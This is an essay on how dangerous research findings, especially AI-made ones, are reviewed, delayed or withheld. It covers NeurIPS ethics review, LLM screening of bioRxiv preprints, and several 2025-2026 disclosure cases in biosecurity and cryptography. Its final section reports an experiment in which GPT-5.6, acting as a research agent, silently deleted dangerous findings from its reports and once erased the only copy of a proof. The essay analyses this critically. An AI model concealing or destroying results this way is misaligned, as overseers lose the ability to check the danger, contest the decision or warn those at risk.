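NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, already has a procedure that resembles journal review. Under its main track handbook (NeurIPS, 2026), reviewers and the area chairs who supervise them can flag a paper that may violate the conference's Code of Ethics. An ethics committee then comments on the paper, and the authors can respond. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments, but the ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper. In extreme cases, the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

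Besides misuse, the committee considers participants' pay, consent, privacy, copyright, discrimination and environmental damage, all of which the code covers. NeurIPS asks authors to consider whether their work could help someone injure people, breach security or deceive. It also asks them to release high-risk models with safeguards and to follow responsible disclosure when they expose a security flaw. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) asked volunteers to assess up to five papers each, mainly between July 6 and 20, and to recommend ways to reduce harm. It describes the process as non-punitive and says it invited authors whose papers were rejected in the past to revise and resubmit them.

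A journal's security advisers also advise without deciding, and both systems depend on someone noticing the problem first. *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024) warns that ordinary reviewers will miss some papers that need closer ethical review. The systems differ more in expertise and time. *Nature* turned to scientists with defence connections, whereas NeurIPS recruits volunteers to cover all of research ethics. Journals could hold the bird flu papers for months, but a conference has to decide by a fixed date. NeurIPS also expects authors to give enough information for others to reproduce their results, so it faces the same conflict over redaction that journal editors faced in 2003.

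Figures on outcomes are sparse and old. NeurIPS rejected four papers on ethical grounds in 2020, according to Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) cites one rejection and several conditional acceptances in 2021. It also reports that the organisers of ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. These counts do not separate misuse from problems such as missing consent, so they don't show that conferences are stricter than journals about dangerous results. But even a few rejections may influence authors. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of computer-security conferences, a former chair argues that people inclined to act unethically have no incentive to change if organisers never reject anyone.

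AI researchers seem fairly open to some form of review. In autumn 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. Of the 524 who took part, 59% agreed that research institutions should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Only 22% thought researchers must always share the trained model, while 84% thought they must always share a general description of their methods. This suggests many would accept withholding the trained model, the part most useful to an unskilled attacker. But the question about review concerned serious discussion inside companies, governments and universities, and respondents might feel differently about a conference that could refuse their paper. Only 17% of those invited took part, and the answers are now seven years old.

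### Preprints come first

By the time a conference rejects a paper, the public may already have read it. NeurIPS lets authors post preprints before and during review, partly so they can establish the date of their work, and a paper may have been online for months when a reviewer flags it. The committee can still improve the conference version, but it cannot recall the preprint. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute expected stricter norms to work because researchers need reputable publications for their careers. Rejection still denies them that credit, but it does not keep a result already posted as a preprint out of circulation.

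For many AI papers, preprint servers are therefore the last point at which anyone could stop publication. arXiv, which hosts much of the field's work, has moderators who check mainly that a submission is genuine scholarship and filed under the right subject, without refereeing it. The biology server bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv do look for dangerous material. Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press told the 2025 National Academies workshop that they pass riskier submissions up through further levels of review, much as the microbiology society does. He said they need more resources and a better way to judge what is concerning.

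Software could do some of the first reading. For *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected 52,713 bioRxiv preprints from 2024 and 2025 and narrowed them to 2,361 by searching titles and abstracts for regulated pathogens, techniques and policy terms. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the 1,000 most recent of these three times each, from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. The team flagged the 232 papers that averaged at least 3 on any criterion, and 114 of these reached that threshold on criteria for dual-use research of concern.

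If the same rate held for all 2,361, the server would have passed about 550 papers to human experts over two years, or roughly five a week. A small specialist team could probably manage that. Those 550 papers would still be about one preprint in a hundred, compared with one biology submission in 2,600 at the Nature group. The study's threshold was much lower than the Nature group's, and an editor would probably publish most of the papers it flagged. One flagged paper, on a bat coronavirus, had a clear public-health purpose and also appeared in *PLoS Pathogens*.

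The method is not yet reliable enough to decide anything by itself. It used only titles and abstracts, although the details most useful for misuse are usually in the methods section. No panel of experts checked the flags. Only 8 of the 17 criteria had repeated scores consistent enough for even tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 gave the papers an average score of 1.16 and a second model gave them 0.19, so the workload depends heavily on the choice of model. Both averages were close to zero for random papers from arXiv and for biology papers without the keywords. This shows that the system can recognise work on dangerous pathogens, which is much easier than identifying which of that work is dangerous to publish. The paper also labels several criteria inconsistently, so its totals are more useful than its breakdown by type.

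Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors declare sensitive work with a checkbox, and that journals keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to researchers whose identity they have confirmed. They do not propose that servers refuse the flagged papers. The checkbox would take little effort, but like the journals' author declarations, it would miss sensitive work if its authors had never considered misuse.

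### Earlier review and tiered access

Imperiale told the workshop that even a better check at publication would come too late. Authors rejected by one journal can submit to others, he said, and most people who review papers for risk "don't know, really, what the concerns are". He wanted researchers to learn about misuse before they begin a project.

Earlier review may be harder to arrange in AI than in biology. Companies often pay for their own AI research, so no outside funder can set conditions. Whittlestone and Ovadya also favoured assessing projects at the start, but noted that much AI research produces general abilities whose uses are hard to foresee. At the National Academies workshop, Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological AI models, said that funders understand the risks less well than developers do. Imperiale answered that developers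 know their work but often overlook its dangers. If both are right, early review would need outside specialists as much as late review does.

Several participants preferred tiered access, with the strongest controls for the most serious threats. Imperiale pointed out that scientists already restrict access to data about human subjects. Sever saw an advantage in releasing a little first and then deciding how much more to reveal, since nobody can take back what is already public.

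Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory doubted that this would work for AI models. He argued that researchers can publish a paper in parts, but that a person either has access to a biological design system or does not. "Once anybody gets access to it, it's out of your control," he said.

Brase's objection is convincing for a model that people can download and copy, but weaker for one that stays on its owner's computers, an arrangement Brundage and colleagues called central access. The owner can limit how fast people use the model, forbid certain purposes and close the accounts of those who break the rules. But users may be able to reconstruct the model from its answers, honest researchers cannot inspect it fully, and a few companies gain more power. A university group presenting at NeurIPS may also be unable to keep such a service running for years.

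Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a research data repository, thought tiered access would be fairly easy to build. She found it harder to say who should be responsible for it, and she did not want to leave the job to researchers. The redaction of the bird flu papers failed partly because nobody had that job in 2012.

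## Dangerous findings made with AI: what was shared, delayed and withheld

Between October 2025 and December 2026, technology companies had to decide how much to reveal about four results that could help someone get around biological or digital safeguards. Only one went through a journal. Three involved AI directly. The fourth, from Google, concerned quantum computers, but AI developers could copy the way Google published it.

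| Result | Who reviewed it before release | Could they forbid release? | How long the companies held it back | What the public received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gap in the screening of DNA orders (October 2025) | The authors, makers of screening software, Microsoft's security staff and *Science* | *Science* could refuse the paper, but not stop the authors from releasing it elsewhere | About two years | The paper, with sensitive data under controlled access |
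| A cheaper quantum attack on common encryption (March 2026) | Google's own researchers | Yes, because Google held the result | Indefinitely, but the secret lasted only days | The claim and a proof of it, without the algorithm |
| A theoretical attack on newer encryption (November 2026) | Outside cryptographers | No | Two weeks from the start of outside review | Full papers and an independent assessment |
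| Weaknesses in encryption now in use (December 2026) | The US government | Unclear | Probably months, with no end date | Only the fact that the weaknesses exist |

### A paper held until the repair was ready

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous toxin or pathogen. In October 2023 Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft finished an internal report on a weakness in these checks, and *Science* published the full study almost two years later. According to Horvitz's summary in *The Paraphrase Project*, the study found that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins so that the software no longer reliably recognised them.

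In the meantime, the team worked on repairs. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, Microsoft's own account, Horvitz and Wittmann took the problem to the heads of two DNA suppliers and then brought in firms that write screening software. Microsoft's security staff advised them to work like a computer emergency response team, which coordinates the repair of software flaws before the public learns of them. Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, one of the software makers, asked whom the team could safely tell. They decided that anyone with the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include.

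By the time the paper came out, the team had developed and installed updates that detected far more of the altered proteins, though not all. Responsible disclosure suited this case much better than GPT-2 because a few companies ran the faulty software and could update it.

The authors placed the sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation that decides who may see them. This is roughly the private channel that the bird flu case lacked, though here the authors had planned for secrecy from the start. IBBIS is separate from Microsoft, but one of the authors, Tessa Alexanian, works there. Microsoft reports that *Science* recognised the arrangement as a model for publishing sensitive research. It has worked for one team that wanted it, which is not much evidence about how authors would behave if an editor imposed it.

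### A proof without the algorithm

In March 2026 Google announced that a quantum computer could break a widely used form of encryption with 1,175 logical qubits, the error-corrected units in which such machines store information. Experts had thought it would take at least twenty times as many. The record in July 2026 was just under 100, so nobody could yet carry out the attack. Google's researchers still judged that publishing the algorithm would make it too easy to misuse or improve, so they tried to convince readers of the result without revealing it.

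They released a zero-knowledge proof instead, which gives evidence that a claim is true without revealing why. A standard illustration uses two balls, one red and one green, and a colour-blind friend who thinks they are identical. The friend holds the balls behind their back, chooses whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they were swapped. Someone who sees the colours is always right, while someone who is bluffing has an even chance in each round, so the chance of bluffing through 20 rounds is (1/2)<sup>20</sup>, less than one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend has good reason to believe that the balls differ but still does not know which one is red. In research, software replaces the friend's questions.

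Bischoff writes in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results* that the approach backfired because the algorithm stayed secret for only a few days. The first version of the proof also had a flaw. A team led by the computer scientist Keegan Ryan found that anyone could use it to "prove" false claims, such as that the attack worked without any of the basic operations it would need. Google and its colleagues corrected the flaw in mid-April.

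The flaw and the loss of secrecy were separate failures. Because of the flaw, readers had no good reason to trust the proof for some weeks, whether or not the algorithm was still secret. Such software errors can be fixed, and outsiders found this one quickly because the proof was public. The loss of secrecy is more worrying for anyone who hopes to copy the method. Once other specialists learn from an announcement that a much more efficient attack exists, and exactly what resources it needs, they know the search is worth their time, and no proof technique can prevent that.

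A sound zero-knowledge proof would still improve on the redaction proposed for the bird flu papers, which would have left most readers to take the authors' word. It shows that a result is true, but other scientists cannot build on the method. Bischoff reports that some experts fear companies with secrets to keep will make such proofs routine. The technique also works only for claims that a computer can check, so a virologist could not use it to show that a virus spreads between ferrets.

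### Two weeks with outside cryptographers

Anthropic chose to publish in full its papers on lattice cryptography, a leading basis for "post-quantum" encryption, which is meant to withstand future quantum computers. Unreleased Anthropic models had found a new quantum attack on some lattice-based systems. The company shared the results with several members of a panel of cryptographers on November 16, 2026, and the papers and the panel's verdict came out together on November 30.

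The Cryptography Incident Review Group concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that, against the current US standards, the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. The discovery still matters because it shows that making lattice systems larger in a certain way would add much less security than cryptographers had believed. Other results in the papers strengthened the case for a less efficient kind of lattice system. The group advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum encryption, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that they can quickly replace a method that fails.

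The reviewers assessed how serious the attack was, not whether to publish it, and they could not have stopped Anthropic from publishing. Their assessment was still useful because it gave the public an outside judgement on the first day. In the bird flu case, by contrast, conflicting accounts of the deadliness of Fouchier's virus circulated for months before the authors clarified them.

Full release also looks right when judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about attackers and defenders. Attackers have no machine that could run the attack, and designers can learn which mathematical structure to avoid. The group expected someone to improve the attack soon, though, and nobody knows yet whether an improved version would threaten the standards. The group also asked AI companies to report their failed attacks, including which systems had resisted and how much effort the companies had spent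 on each. Journals rarely get such a record from authors, and here it would help defenders choose which systems to rely on.

Two weeks may be too short for a harder case. The group called its assessment "initial", and it used AI models to optimise the attack and estimate its cost. If AI systems keep producing results at this rate, outside reviewers will probably need the same tools to keep up.

### Weaknesses that nobody has named

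On December 2, two days after the lattice papers, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and also protects government communications, called for the move to post-quantum encryption to speed up immediately, citing private disclosures from AI companies. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers, did not affect the post-quantum standards and posed no immediate threat to the public.

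The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They have not said who made the final decision on the announcement, or whether the details will ever be published.

This secrecy caused alarm within days. Neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected standards, or said whether the findings weaken them or break them completely. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes the speculation that followed, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being exposed. Two findings in one week, one public and one secret, added to the confusion. Bitcoin fell sharply and shares in security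 companies rose, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*. A US official felt obliged to say that people did not need to hoard food.

The case for withholding the methods is still strong, because an organisation can move to the new standards without knowing exactly what is wrong with the old ones. There is less reason to withhold the names of the affected standards, since a bank that runs several kinds of encryption now has to guess which to replace first. But naming them would also tell attackers where to look, and after Google's experience the companies had reason to fear that a small hint would be enough.

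### Whether to pause the research as well

The government also wanted less of this research to happen. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The Trump administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal the work.

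VandeHei found it unclear whether every company had complied. A day later, two anonymous sources told Reuters that all three had, according to the Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). Google's work had almost stopped in November, and one source said Anthropic's had been on hold since October. If so, Anthropic released its lattice papers during the pause, which suggests the request did not cover everything the company had already found.

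The same sources said the NSA is considering further rules, which might require people in the AI industry to hold government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and might give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. The pause was formally a request, like the health department's request to *PNAS* over the milk paper. But VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased AI models, and a company that needs the government's goodwill for its next model is less able than a journal to refuse.

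The NSA tried a milder approach in the early 1980s. Cryptographers could voluntarily send it their papers before publication, as a study group convened by the American Council on Education had recommended. The agency could ask them to change or withhold a paper but could not compel them. In the 1990s the government went further and tried to control the use and export of strong encryption programs, an effort that Geo News describes as a failure.

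Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner, supports responsible disclosure, including delayed publication, when defenders need time to assess a threat and respond (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She objects to slowing legitimate research, because that does not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries, and because people trust encryption that has survived open attempts to break it. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field, but her argument does not depend on it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating, saying that the government was right to decide how such work happens and who sees it.

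Whether a pause in the work helps depends largely on how an adversary would get the result. If theft is most likely, a pause helps because it leaves nothing new to steal. If rivals will find the same weaknesses themselves, a pause mainly keeps American defenders from learning what to prepare for. The joint statement gives some support to the second view, since two companies separately found weaknesses within a few months, although they have not said whether these were the same ones.

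The timing supports the same conclusion. One of the Reuters sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, and many other organisations will surely take longer. If the 90-day figure applied to code-breaking, which nobody has shown, then by early 2027 a rival could reach findings from the autumn of 2026, while much of the internet was still exposed. Withholding the methods would then give defenders a few useful months, but not enough time to finish replacing their encryption. Stopping the research would not speed up that replacement.

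The pause also has a downside for the researchers. One source told Reuters that officials may classify the work of some cryptographers from outside the United States and bar them from seeing it. Requiring researchers to show their findings to the NSA first would in effect add a third category between open and classified research. The NSA would run it while having its own use for unpublished weaknesses, a conflict of interest that neither journal editors nor the NSABB had.

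### When an AI agent is the first to know

In all four cases, a person knew about the result early enough to decide what to do with it. An AI agent doing research alone could make that decision before any person has seen the result. *GPT-5.6 won't be Oppenheimer* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) tests how OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 would behave in that position.

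Each model read a scenario in which it was an autonomous research agent that had made and verified a discovery no human could make in a lifetime. It had to report its progress to an organisation, and the report was the only message it could send. The experimenters also warned it that the reports often leaked to the military. Each prompt contained one main finding and two or three additional ones from mathematics, biology or physics. The experimenters tried eight main findings in each field, five of which had both harmful and beneficial uses. They never told the models that a finding was dangerous. In one prompt, for instance, they wrote that the agent had proved a fast way to factor large numbers, without adding that this would break much of today's encryption.

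GPT-5.6 left the dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports. In 57% of episodes it deleted the finding without telling anyone. Once, it erased the only copy of the factoring proof, read the routine files and reported only the ordinary findings. The other three models rarely deleted a finding, and when they did, they always noted the deletion in the report.

The scenario pushed the models towards secrecy. They had no private way to raise a concern, and the warning about leaks implied that any honest report would reach the military. No human could have repeated the discovery, so deleting it also seemed to remove the danger for good. Deleting a real result would seldom do that. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. For these reasons, the percentages are a poor guide to how often an agent would behave this way in a real laboratory. The difference between the models is more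 informative, because all four faced the same scenario and only GPT-5.6 regularly hid what it had done.

GPT-5.6 did better than most of the life scientists in the seminars Harris cited at the first step of review, which is noticing that a result could be misused. But it then went further than any journal can. Authors whose paper is refused still have their work and can contest the decision, but if an agent silently deletes a result, nobody can object, check whether the danger was real or warn those at risk. If an agent had deleted its findings about the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found, the encryption would have been just as weak, and the NSA would have had nothing from that agent on which to base a warning.

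An agent can also do harm by putting everything in a routine report, if many people read the report or it leaks. It is better to leave the details out and tell a responsible person that something is missing. The agents in the experiment could have done only half of this, because they had a single message and no private channel. A laboratory can provide such a channel and store copies of an agent's results where the agent cannot delete them.
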